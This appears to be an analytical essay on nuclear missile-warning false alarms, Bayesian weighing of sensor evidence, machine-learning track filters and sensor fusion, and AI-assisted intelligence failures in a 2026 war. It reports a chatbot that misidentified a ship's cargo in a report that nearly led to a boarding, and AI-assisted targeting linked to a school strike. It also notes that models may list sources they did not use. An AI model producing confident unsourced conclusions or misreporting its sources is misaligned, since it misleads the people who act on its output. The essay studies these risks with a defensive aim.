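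A false-alarm rate means little without knowing which events it counts. Conferences on possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, but officers held no threat assessment conferences after 1980. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. She counts only the six highest-level conferences as false alarms, while two earlier modelers, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, counted every conference on a possible threat, which would make 999. Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* gives about 1,500 false alarms for 1979 through 1982, which matches none of Marsh's columns.

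Marsh counts six threat assessment conferences among nearly 19,000 lower ones, or about 3 in 10,000, so the example's rate of 1 in 10,000 is the right order of magnitude but somewhat too low. At Marsh's rate, the satellite alarm would be about 0.3% likely to be real in calm times and about 75% in a crisis. The comparison is loose, because officers had screened the data before they called the higher conference. Marsh also writes that the sensor site had no launch on its display in any of the six cases. That cannot be right for March 1980, when the sensors were tracking real Soviet missiles.

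### False alarms against missed attacks

A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that isn't there or by missing one that is. Marsh writes that nobody can make one error less likely without making the other more likely. This is true for a given set of sensors, where the only choice is how much evidence to require before reporting an attack. Suppose operators made the satellites in the example more sensitive, so that they caught 99.9% of attacks but raised a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless events. They would catch nine more attacks in every thousand, but the likelihood ratio would drop from 9,900 to 999, and the chance that an alarm in calm times was real would fall from 1% to 0.1%. However, adding a better or independent sensor can reduce both errors.

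The evidence needed before acting on a warning depends on the harm each kind of error would do, so it differs from one action to another. The usual rule in decision theory is to act when the odds of an attack exceed the harm of acting on a false alarm divided by the harm of not acting on a real one. Bombers can return to base after a false alarm, as Marsh points out, but nobody can recall a land-based missile. A 1% chance of attack is easily enough to justify telephoning a radar site and may be enough to justify sending crews to their aircraft, but it is far too low to justify a launch.

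Timing also matters, because a warning that leaves defenders too little time to carry out their plans is little better than none. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) therefore treats the decision as one of when to warn. It applies Bayes' rule repeatedly as signals come in, using the days before Pearl Harbor as its case. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four launch policies, from waiting for warheads to land to launching on warning. For each policy, they proposed a way to calculate the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond.

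Marsh did calculations for two policies of launching before the enemy's warheads land. Under the looser policy, launch-on-warning, the president could act on a report from one family of sensors, such as the satellites. Under the stricter policy, launch-under-attack, the satellites and the radars must both report the attack. She estimated one false alarm a year by dividing six alarms by six years, although her table covers seven. Under launch-on-warning, the president would face each of these alarms, and an accidental war would follow if the president believed one and retaliated.

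Under the stricter policy, two false alarms would have to overlap. An ICBM flies for about 30 minutes and a launch order takes at least three to carry out, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh assumed that alarms arrive independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). If that rate is λ, the chance that the next alarm comes within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when t is short. At one alarm a year, this is 27 minutes divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, and the expected wait for a double false alarm is about 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, with a window of nine minutes, the expected wait is about 58,400 years.

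Marsh considers these figures cautious because her calculation includes pairs of alarms from the same family of sensors, and a convincing pair would also have to agree on where the missiles came from and where they would land. But the figures depend on the alarms being independent, and the faults of November 1979 and June 1980 were downstream of the sensors, where one error could produce a false alarm that seemed to come from any of them. The June fault recurred after three days, while her formula gives less than a 1% chance of a second alarm that soon. If only one false alarm in 100 came from a fault common to both families of sensors, officers could expect a double alarm about once a century.

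Her timeline for the decision holds up better. It gives the president about 20 minutes to respond to an ICBM attack if the commander reports it on satellite data alone. Waiting for a slow radar confirmation would take about three of those minutes. In the example, the odds of a real attack would rise a hundredfold if the radar confirmed it and fall to a twentieth if the radar detected nothing, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. For a missile from a nearby submarine, the radar might not report until nine and a half minutes into a 12-minute flight, leaving the president no time to decide. Waiting for radar, as the stricter policy requires, would then rule out launching before the missile lands.

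Commanders in overseas theaters use "assured" warning, which favors speed in this trade-off, because short-range missiles leave them little time. According to Hayes, the unit that detects a launch reports it by voice to local forces and the Missile Warning Center at the same time, so forces hear the warning before the center has verified it. For attacks on North America, verification is supposed to come first.

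The difference is reasonable because theater forces use the warning mainly to take shelter and ready their defenses. Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms* describes a warning of incoming ballistic missiles at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. The base canceled it once the launches proved to be part of a planned Russian military exercise. Interrupting a morning's work is much less harmful than leaving people in the open during a real attack.

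The base rate is also different in a theater at war. If 1 event in 10 is an attack, even a hurried report with a likelihood ratio of 100 is about 92% likely to be true. In peacetime, when 1 event in a million is an attack, the same report would almost certainly be false. Since the satellites and the ground station serve both purposes, an officer assessing a threat to North America needs to know whether a report was issued under the quick rule or the strict one. The instruction accounts for part of this problem by treating a wrong missile type as an error in itself, because the label prompts actions at the strategic level.

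### The unknown base rate

The prior is the weak point of the calculation. There have been too few nuclear attacks to establish how often they occur, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that with so little evidence the probabilities "may be fuzzy." Intelligence does not solve the problem because there are no data on which signs reliably precede a preemptive nuclear attack, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out. A country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears a strike, so the likelihood ratio of those preparations could be close to 1.

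Estimates of the wider risk are very uncertain. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used Marsh's counts to estimate how likely the United States or Russia was to launch in response to a false alarm. Their 90% interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.07 a year, a 350-fold range. They assumed that a serious crisis comes about once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days, so crises took up roughly a thousandth of the time but accounted for about half of the average risk. Much of that result comes from the assumptions, because they had no past case from which to estimate how likely leaders would be to launch in a crisis and treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

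A crisis raises the prior probability of an attack at the moment when a false alarm is most dangerous. According to Bruce Blair, quoted in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Severe tension and one faulty sensor could therefore have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way.

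Counting tension as one of the two confirmations has some basis in the arithmetic. In the example, moving from calm to crisis multiplies the prior by about 1,000, which is more than the independent radar contributes. But tension lasts for weeks, so every false alarm during a crisis would already have one of its two confirmations. At Marsh's rate of one false alarm a year, the chance of one during a 30-day crisis is about 8%.

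Blair also wrote that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. That could be correct, and it makes a blank screen hard to interpret. In the crisis example, a working radar that detects nothing lowers the chance of attack from 91% to 33%. Suppose instead that the radar has failed, that an attacker would disable it half the time, and that it is out of service a tenth of the time when there is no attack. The outage then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the chance of attack from 91% to about 98%. An officer has to find out whether the radar is working before treating a blank screen as evidence for or against an attack.

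Crises also make innocent events more frequent and more alarming. Bracken describes the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when American headquarters received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a Turkish air force alert, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were a smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. Officers took the coincidence as evidence that the events were connected. The Turkish alert was not separate evidence, because the Turks were reacting to the swans.

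Anyone who raises the prior in a crisis should therefore also ask whether the false-alarm rate has risen. In the example, a tenfold rise would reduce the likelihood ratio to 990 and the chance of a real attack from 91% to about 50%.

A low prior can also lead officers to dismiss a real warning. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Soviet officers could dismiss alarms partly because they expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis and knew that their equipment was unreliable. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognized it as a mistake. An attacker could exploit this skepticism. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* suggests that an adversary might feed officers harmless explanations for real signs of an attack, or cause false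 alarms beforehand so that they hesitate to declare an emergency.

The calculation is still useful because some of its results hold whatever the prior is. With a likelihood ratio of 9,900, an alarm is more likely real than false only if more than about 1 event in 10,000 is an attack. To be 99% sure that the alarm is real, an officer would have to believe that about 1 event in 100 is an attack. One can see that this belief is extraordinary without knowing the exact prior, and the officer can reasonably ask anyone urging a launch on that evidence to defend it.

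Priors are also easier to debate when officers convert them into how often or how soon they would expect an attack. NORAD held 3,294 routine conferences in 1983, about nine a day. If each conference counts as one event, a prior of 1 in a million implies an attack about once every 300 years. The crisis prior of 1 in 1,000 implies a roughly one in four chance of an attack within the next 30 days, and an adviser who is unwilling to state that chance openly should not use that prior.

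The likelihood ratio of a second sensor does not depend on the prior either, so two officers who disagree about the adversary's intentions can still agree on which radar to call. Multiplying by likelihood ratios also protects against too much skepticism. Starting from 1 in a million, the satellite alarm and an independent radar raise the chance of attack to about 50%, and another independent confirmation with a ratio of 100 raises it to 99%. The only exception is an officer who starts by giving an attack zero probability, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

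An officer can weigh a warning against a prior only if he receives the evidence separately from the conclusion. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* criticizes the Soviet system for showing Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike" when the satellite had measured a flash. He could have weighed a flash against his prior, but "launch" was a conclusion that already included somebody's assumptions about how likely a launch was. A program that merges sensor data with intelligence could hide the same step inside a single percentage. If it reports a 91% chance of attack that already accounts for a crisis, an officer who raises his estimate because of the crisis counts it twice. The program should therefore report its prior separately from the likelihood ratio of the sensor evidence, so that the officer can substitute his own prior and still use the sensor evidence.

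## Reaching the sensor data behind a missile warning

To weigh the evidence for a warning separately from someone else's conclusion, an officer has to see that evidence. Each processing step between the sensor and the commander discards part of what the sensor recorded, so how much the officer can check depends on how many steps back they can view the data in a minute or two.

### From an infrared image to a label

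*Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how a new group of satellites in low orbit tracks possible missiles. An infrared sensor turns incoming heat into an image. A processor on the satellite filters out the background, known as clutter, and picks out points that might be missiles, called detections. It links detections from successive images into a two-dimensional track, which records where the object appears in the sensor's view, how it moves and how bright it is. Computers on the ground then combine tracks from several satellites into a three-dimensional track, which gives the object's path through space, including its altitude and speed. Finally, software or a person attaches a label, such as a missile type or a commander's YES.

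No public test seems to have measured how much crews can read at each level under time pressure, so the table gives rough estimates based on what the data at each level contain.

| Level | What a trained person could judge in one or two minutes | What they could not judge |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared images | From a short clip, whether a bright spot exists, lasts and moves | A dim target in clutter, or a full stream covering a continent |
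| Detections | Whether the spot recurs from image to image, and how far it exceeds the threshold | What the filter removed |
| Two-dimensional track | Whether the object brightens and moves like a burning rocket | Its distance, and so its true speed and altitude |
| Fused track | Speed, altitude, heading and possible impact area | Whether each sensor would have reported the object on its own |
| Label | Whether it conflicts with other reports | Why the system produced it |

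The most useful levels of data for a quick challenge are probably the two kinds of track and a short clip of the image. The label is the fastest to read but gives an officer almost nothing to check.

Older warning satellites send their raw data to the ground, but the new ones will mainly send two-dimensional tracks, with raw data only as capacity and bandwidth allow. On the trial satellites, an operator had to order a 10-minute recording, which took several days to reach the ground because there were only two ground stations and no relay network. The Space Development Agency, which is buying the satellites, expects the operational ones to have a constant connection. But as of July 2025, only two of the four trial contractors had shown that they could link satellites by laser in orbit. An officer who doubts a track may be unable to see the image it came from before the missile would land.

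A short clip cropped from the sensor image would be enough for many challenges. Thirty frames of 64 by 64 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, take up about 0.25 megabytes, so clips for a raid of 200 missiles would total about 50 megabytes. If satellites attached a clip to every new track, officers would not have to request one during an alarm.

The agency plans at least 300 to 500 satellites, including the relay satellites that carry the data. By GAO's counts, the first three operational batches would have some 616 satellites, about 160 of them for tracking. Each tracking satellite can observe a given area for only about 10 minutes, so following an ICBM through a 30-minute flight requires combining observations from several satellites. No crew could watch that many images, so automatic processing is unavoidable.

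That processing has had little testing in orbit. The trial satellites launched without the software for it, and the first received it in March 2025, after nearly two years in space. The first operational satellites launched in September 2025, before ground testing was complete. Satellites in low orbit move quickly over the ground, so the background changes constantly, and they have to detect dimmer targets than older satellites did. Defense officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the project.

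### What filtering software removes

Crews have good reason to want a filter. In *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Sodders (2023) reported that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Together these figures imply about five real launches a month, but by Hayes's figures crews detect more than that on one quiet shift. The ratio may therefore include tracks that software discards before anyone sees them.

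Northrop Grumman developed False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American warning satellites. The software compares dozens of features of a track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, with patterns learned from archives of real and false tracks. According to Sodders, a study of more than 100,000 tracks showed that it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, gives 70%. At the quoted ratio of 1,200 false tracks to each real one, between 240 and 360 false tracks would remain for each real one.

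The claim that the software lost no real events is hard to evaluate because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the study. If the mix was also 1,200 to 1, there were only about 83. With no losses among 83 tracks, the true loss rate could still be as high as 3.6%, using the standard 95% bound of three divided by the number of cases. That rate would hardly matter in a raid by hundreds of familiar missiles, since the filter would keep nearly all the tracks. It would matter more if there were only one missile. The risk is also greater with a new type of missile, because the filter could reject every missile of that type for the same reason. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the company would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared.

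Public descriptions also differ on what happens to a doubtful track. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators," while Stengel said the system would show operators a track that did not seem like a real missile and let them decide. The difference matters because officers can't challenge the software's judgment if it hides a track instead of marking it "probably false." If the software does hide tracks, it should keep them in a list that crews can open during an alarm.

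Filtering also makes some of an officer's own checks less useful. The filter has already removed most tracks with an implausible speed or altitude, so an officer who finds a track's speed plausible learns little that the software had not already used. A better check would use a source outside the filter, such as a radar or the original image.

The software's status is unclear. Sodders gave early 2025 as the target for operational acceptance, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, expected operational use that year. No public announcement seems to have followed, and Northrop Grumman still calls the software a "concept" on its page.

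Other machine learning has probably entered service. On 23 September 2025 a warning squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado accepted new processing software for infrared satellites, part of a program called FORGE. SciTec (2025), the contractor, says the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and has made the system much more sensitive. Space Systems Command, which manages the program for the Space Force, does not mention AI in its account of the delivery. SciTec has a commercial reason to advertise AI, but it also wrote the software and knows what the code contains.

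If SciTec is right, crews already depend on learned models to some degree, and the greater sensitivity will increase the need for filters. SciTec also says it can now deliver improvements continuously. That should let it fix faults sooner, but an officer's knowledge of the system's quirks, which helped Petrov in 1983, may go out of date with each new version.

### How fusion can undo the second confirmation

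The main technical danger is that a single model could filter or fuse both the infrared and the radar data. Its mistakes could then appear in both of the confirmations that dual phenomenology requires.

Suppose sunlight on a cloud produces an infrared spot that looks like a launch, and several minutes later a radar picks up faint noise near the predicted path. Software that handled only the radar data would discard the noise. A model that receives both feeds has learned that a radar track often follows a bright spot, so it may classify the noise as the expected missile. The display then shows the launch as confirmed by both satellite and radar. In the earlier worked example, sharing software this way cuts the value of radar confirmation from a factor of 100 to a factor of 2. The same model could also suppress a real radar track because the satellite data showed no launch.

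Combining the data is still useful when no single sensor provides enough evidence. Two weak signals that agree in time and place can reveal a dim missile that programs analyzing each sensor separately would miss. But the model's combined result already uses the satellite and radar data, so it would be a mistake to count all three as separate confirmations.

The Pentagon's plan to link its data would make this problem more immediate. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) requested proposals, due by 24 September 2026, for software to combine satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, live video and classified intelligence reports. The software must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile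 defense, and DIU does not mention nuclear command. However, officers assessing a possible nuclear attack would clearly have a use for the combined data.

Some of DIU's requirements would help those officers. The software must provide confidence scores, transparent reasoning and the provenance of its data, and vendors must document their models and their training and test data for the government. But the listed requirements do not include keeping the infrared and radar chains separate. A provenance record might show that a radar contributed to an alert without showing whether the radar would have raised an alarm by itself. DIU also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone," which an officer probably could not verify by eye in two minutes.

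Two programs can make the same errors even if they never exchange data during an alarm. If engineers used satellite detections to label the radar tracks in a training set, the radar model could learn the satellites' mistakes. Shared suppliers can also lead to shared errors. GAO found that several of the new satellites' contractors use the same provider for their infrared sensor and clutter filter. GAO presents this as an advantage because lessons from the trial satellites carry over, but it also means that satellites from different manufacturers could miss the same target or report the same patch of glare as a missile.

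FORGE will add another shared component, which Space Operations Command says will support the older SBIRS satellites, their replacements, and the new constellations in medium and low orbit. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that the Space Force needs to gather and fuse data from sensors in orbit and on the ground. Developers have also worked on learned filters for radar. One project aimed to remove non-threatening objects from missile-defense radar data, according to a summary cleared for release in December 2020 and posted on Inknowvation, a website that lists government research awards. These sources don't show that one model already handles both infrared and radar data for nuclear warning, but the means to build one exist.

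### Designs that preserve independence

Engineers could preserve independent confirmation in several ways, each of which would catch different errors.

| Design | Error it could expose | Error it could miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate infrared and radar processing, with different software and training data | A fault in either program | A fault in the messages or displays that both use | Two systems to build and maintain |
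| An unfused display beside the fused one | A weak signal that fusion turned into a confirmation | A fault in software that processed the data before fusion | More for crews to read |
| A simple physics check on speed and trajectory | Impossible motion or a missile that appears in mid-flight | Realistic test data | False doubts about unusual weapons |
| A visible list of rejected tracks | A real missile that the filter removed | A missile that no sensor detected | Time to search the list |

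Processing each sensor's data separately matters most. Showing radar tracks apart from infrared tracks adds little if the same model produced both. If the processing is separate, the second display needs to show only whether each sensor reported the object without help from the other, was working, and should have been able to see the object yet.

Separate processing does not justify suppressing every warning from a single sensor. If two independent sensors each detect 90% of launches, a rule that requires both catches 81% of launches, while a rule that accepts either catches 99%. The article in War on the Rocks describes this problem in the system that detects nuclear explosions, where software may require several sensors to agree before it issues a report. Insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome." A display can avoid this problem by showing single-sensor reports marked as unconfirmed.

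The physics check is the cheapest design and the easiest to explain. A ballistic missile needs a certain minimum speed, when its last motor stops, to cover a given distance. If one ignores the air, the Earth's rotation and the missile's height when the motor stops, the formula is:

v² = (GM/R) × 2s/(1 + s)

Here v is the speed, GM/R is the Earth's gravitational parameter divided by its radius (about 62.6 km²/s²), and s is the sine of half the angle between the launch point and the target, measured at the Earth's center. The minimum speed is about 2.2 kilometers per second for a target 500 kilometers away, 5.9 for 5,000 kilometers and 7.2 for 10,000. An object that stops accelerating at 3 kilometers per second can travel only about 1,000 kilometers, unless another stage fires. If the software has labeled it an ICBM heading for another continent, the officer has a specific reason to object.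 Crews could keep these figures on a printed card.

Such a check would have caught some past false alarms, but probably not all. It would have flagged the one in June 1980, when a screen showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed without first showing them in flight. It would probably have missed the simulated attack of November 1979, because engineers had designed it to be realistic. It might also have missed the false alarm of October 1979, when a West Coast radar detected a rocket body, since an object falling out of orbit moves at missile-like speeds. Catching that error would require comparing the object with the catalog of known satellites and debris.

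The physics check is also less reliable for newer weapons. Hypersonic weapons can maneuver, and GAO notes that this makes established tracking methods less effective. A track that fails the check should therefore prompt a closer look, and the software should not delete it automatically.

### Ways around the computer

An officer can also bypass the processing by asking the crew at the sensor site. Under SI 534-16, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, these crews read event data aloud to the Missile Warning Center if the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain fail. Voice reports are routine for missiles aimed at forces overseas.

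In the script Hayes quotes for the first overseas report, the crew gives its call sign, says whether there has been one launch or several, names the nearest country and, where local plans require it, lists the areas at risk. The script includes neither a description of the signal nor the crew's confidence in it, so the officer has little to challenge without asking for both. The wording of the question matters because a crew asked to "confirm" a launch may look at the same processed track and repeat it. Asking whether the bright spot is visible in the unfiltered image, or whether anyone is servicing the radar, requires the crew to look at something else.

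Under the instruction, the center should expect some users not to respond in a real event, because they may have more urgent work. A procedure for challenging a warning therefore can't depend on reaching one particular person.

Officers can also check a warning by viewing the launch from two angles, which the instruction calls stereo coverage. A single infrared satellite measures the direction of a bright spot but not its distance, so a cloud and a missile high above it can appear at the same point. Two satellites in different positions can locate the object because their lines of sight cross there. Sunlight reflected toward one satellite will usually miss the other, which is why Soviet engineers added a satellite with a different view after Petrov's false alarm. But both satellites use infrared sensors and may share software, so a second angle does not replace radar.

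Officers can use sensor status ratings to see which of these checks are available. The ratings circulate within the military and are not public. For strategic warning, green means that an infrared or radar system covers at least 75% of its threat area, yellow means 25 to 74.9%, and red means less. The theater system has a different scale, so an officer who sees "green" has to know which scale it comes from. In the theater system, a unit's overall rating is the worst of its ratings for sensors, processors and communications, and for the older satellites an area is green only if two of them can see all of it.

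The ratings also miss short failures. Theater units must immediately report a change in status, its cause and the expected repair time if they expect the change to last longer than two minutes, so a sensor could be out for 90 seconds during an alarm without anyone having to report it. None of the three theater criteria covers whether a model works well on unfamiliar data, so a system could be rated green while its filter was discarding detections of real missiles.

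SI 534-16 describes a network that sends event data over both a fast everyday link and a slower one built to survive an attack. The correlation center currently deletes the slow copy as a duplicate once the fast one arrives. If software compared the two copies before the deletion, it could catch a device that was altering messages on one of the links, as the faulty chip did in June 1980. The comparison would not detect errors already in the data when they entered the links.

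An attack would weaken most of these checks. The fast link is the one not built to survive an attack, so detailed data would probably be among the first things lost. Accidents can also disrupt operations. Hayes quotes testimony that burst water pipes caused significant outages at STRATCOM's headquarters in December 2010 and January 2011. The military has improved its backups since, and Space Systems Command reports that new mobile ground stations for SBIRS, designed to work in degraded conditions, entered service in April 2025. The large constellation should also help, because losing one satellite among hundreds matters less than losing one of a handful. But if all the satellites use the same filter, having more of them does not protect against the filter's mistakes.

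Sensors that detect nuclear explosions work without tracking a missile, and War on the Rocks describes their false-alarm rate as extremely low. If a screen shows that warheads have landed but working explosion sensors have detected nothing, the screen is probably wrong. These sensors can't help an officer assess a missile that is still in flight.

These checks require people who can interpret what they find. As satellites send fewer raw images, crews will have fewer chances to practice reading them and may lose the skill. No public evidence shows that this has happened. The nearest evidence is a War on the Rocks article that criticizes nuclear exercises for being scripted months in advance, rewarding perfect procedure and rarely including the unexpected. The article also describes two American privates who saw an unusually large radar echo on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack in 1941.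 They had been using the radar mainly for practice. They tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the aircraft, but headquarters told them the planes were friendly.

Crews could practice regularly with the archive behind Northrop Grumman's filter, which contains real and false tracks from working satellites. They could try to tell the two apart without seeing how the software classified them.

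## Tracing the sources of an AI-assisted intelligence assessment

An officer who doubts a missile track may be able to look at the infrared clip behind it. It is harder to inspect the evidence for an intelligence assessment, such as a judgment about how ready an adversary's forces are or about a ship's cargo, because many people gathered that evidence over days or weeks.

A false assessment can also make a later alarm look far more credible than it is. In the earlier worked example, a higher prior alone raised the chance that a satellite alarm was real from 1% to 91%. If that higher prior came from a false assessment, the 91% would be wrong even though the satellites had performed as expected. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in nuclear command "and beyond" may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.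 It recommends that nuclear states examine their conventional platforms and sensors for this risk too.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the U.S. military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had written the report with the help of an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

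According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up this conclusion in the usual layout of a military intelligence report. Readers could not tell from the familiar format where the content had come from, as with the exercise data on NORAD's screens in 1979.

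Commanders acted on the report. According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's article at length, two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped to produce it, and called off the interception.

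One source said the episode "almost started a war," which is an opinion about how China would have responded. The ship's crew might have let the boarding party search and leave. Still, American forces would have boarded a Chinese ship by force during another war, and Chinese commanders would have had to guess why.

Much about the case is still unknown. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that its destination is also unreported. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) points out larger gaps in what is known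 about exactly how the analyst used AI and how officials eventually discovered the error.

Those gaps matter because different errors call for different checks. Anyone who opened the manifest could have caught a misread entry in a minute, but a reader would have needed the original intercept to see that the chatbot had applied a report about another ship to this one. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion. That is plausible, but the known facts fit the other two explanations as well. The closer look may have been routine, or one person may have happened to be suspicious. Nobody outside the military can say which, so the case is weak evidence that the usual review works.

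Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their data. She said AI makes it easier for them to be confident while they have "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from." The problem probably extends beyond one analyst. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and Schuler reports that military and intelligence organizations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

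### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Agahi counted at least 123 children among the dead. The U.S. military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World published *TARGETING OVERHAUL* in September.

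The best-supported explanation is outdated target data. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but military intelligence had not adequately updated its record. CNN reported that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators found two central failures, according to a summary in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*: staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and the military's systems did not exchange data.

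These accounts agree, but several of them seem to draw on one Pentagon inquiry that remains unpublished, so they are not fully separate confirmations.

The role of AI is less certain. The strike came during a campaign that relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software analyzes data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Bloomberg also cited officials involved in the Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI among the contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) repeats that list, but the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause.

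EconoTimes reports that the inquiry has not resolved what AI contributed to the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads U.S. Central Command, said forces used AI tools to help choose targets and that humans approved the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said he believes a human made the final decision. Even if Maven recommended the school, officers working from the same database without AI might have chosen it too.

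AI may have contributed mainly by increasing the pace. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Officers could have had longer than that to review each target, because many people worked in parallel and could have prepared targets in advance. But at that rate, few targets could have received a fresh look on the day. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

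Afterward, Palantir upgraded Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to Keating, who cites Bloomberg. Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports.

Whether these changes would prevent a similar strike depends on the sources used in the second review. Software can search thousands of records for old dates far faster than staff can, but if it checks a target against the same database, it will find the same outdated entry and confirm it. At Minab, a review would have needed a recent image of the building or the analyst's note, which apparently never reached the people choosing targets.

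### What a source record contains

The provenance record for an assessment starts with the original reports, in a form the reader can open. For each report, it should give the date the evidence was collected separately from the date the report was written or filed. It should list the processing steps, such as translation or image recognition, and name the model, its version and the question the analyst asked it. It should also show what people changed in the model's draft and whether several reports trace back to one origin.

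U.S. intelligence analysts already have to do some of this. Intelligence Community Directive 206, a sourcing rule that the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015, requires them to cite their sources and describe what affects each source's quality, including age and possible deception. The rule predates chatbots, so it was not written for a model that reads the sources and drafts the conclusion.

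Software should record a model's sources as the model works. If the model has to list them afterwards, it may produce a plausible list that differs from what it used. A log of the files the model opened avoids that problem, but it can't show whether a file supports the sentence that cites it.

The following screen is an invented example. At 14:00 on 10 May, an officer receives the assessment "Country A has probably moved nuclear warheads to Site K."

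| Item | Evidence collected | Filed | Earliest origin | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Satellite image | 2 March | 9 May | Satellite pass | Guards and trucks at a bunker |
| 2. Intercepted call | 8 May | 8 May | The call | "Special cargo" has arrived |
| 3. Allied intelligence report | Not given | 9 May | The call in item 2 | Warheads have arrived |
| 4. News article | 9 May | 10 May | Item 3, and so the same call | Warheads have arrived |
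| 5. Satellite image, unused in the draft | 9 May | 9 May | Satellite pass | No guards or trucks at the bunker |

Three lines appear below the table:

- **Processing:** a language model, version 4.2, translated the call and drafted the text from items 1 to 4.
- **Human edits:** at 11:20 the analyst changed "may have moved" to "has probably moved."
- **Separate origins behind the draft:** two.

Item 1 is the stale source. It looks new because somebody filed it yesterday, but the satellite took the image 69 days ago. A record with only the filing date would have hidden the image's age, much as the Minab database kept an old description of a building.

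Items 2, 3 and 4 are circular reporting, in which one piece of information comes back through several channels and looks like confirmation. An analyst can detect it by tracing each item to its original source and counting the different sources. All three items trace back to one telephone call. The caller mentioned only "special cargo," and the word "warheads" first appears in the allied report, so someone added that interpretation there.

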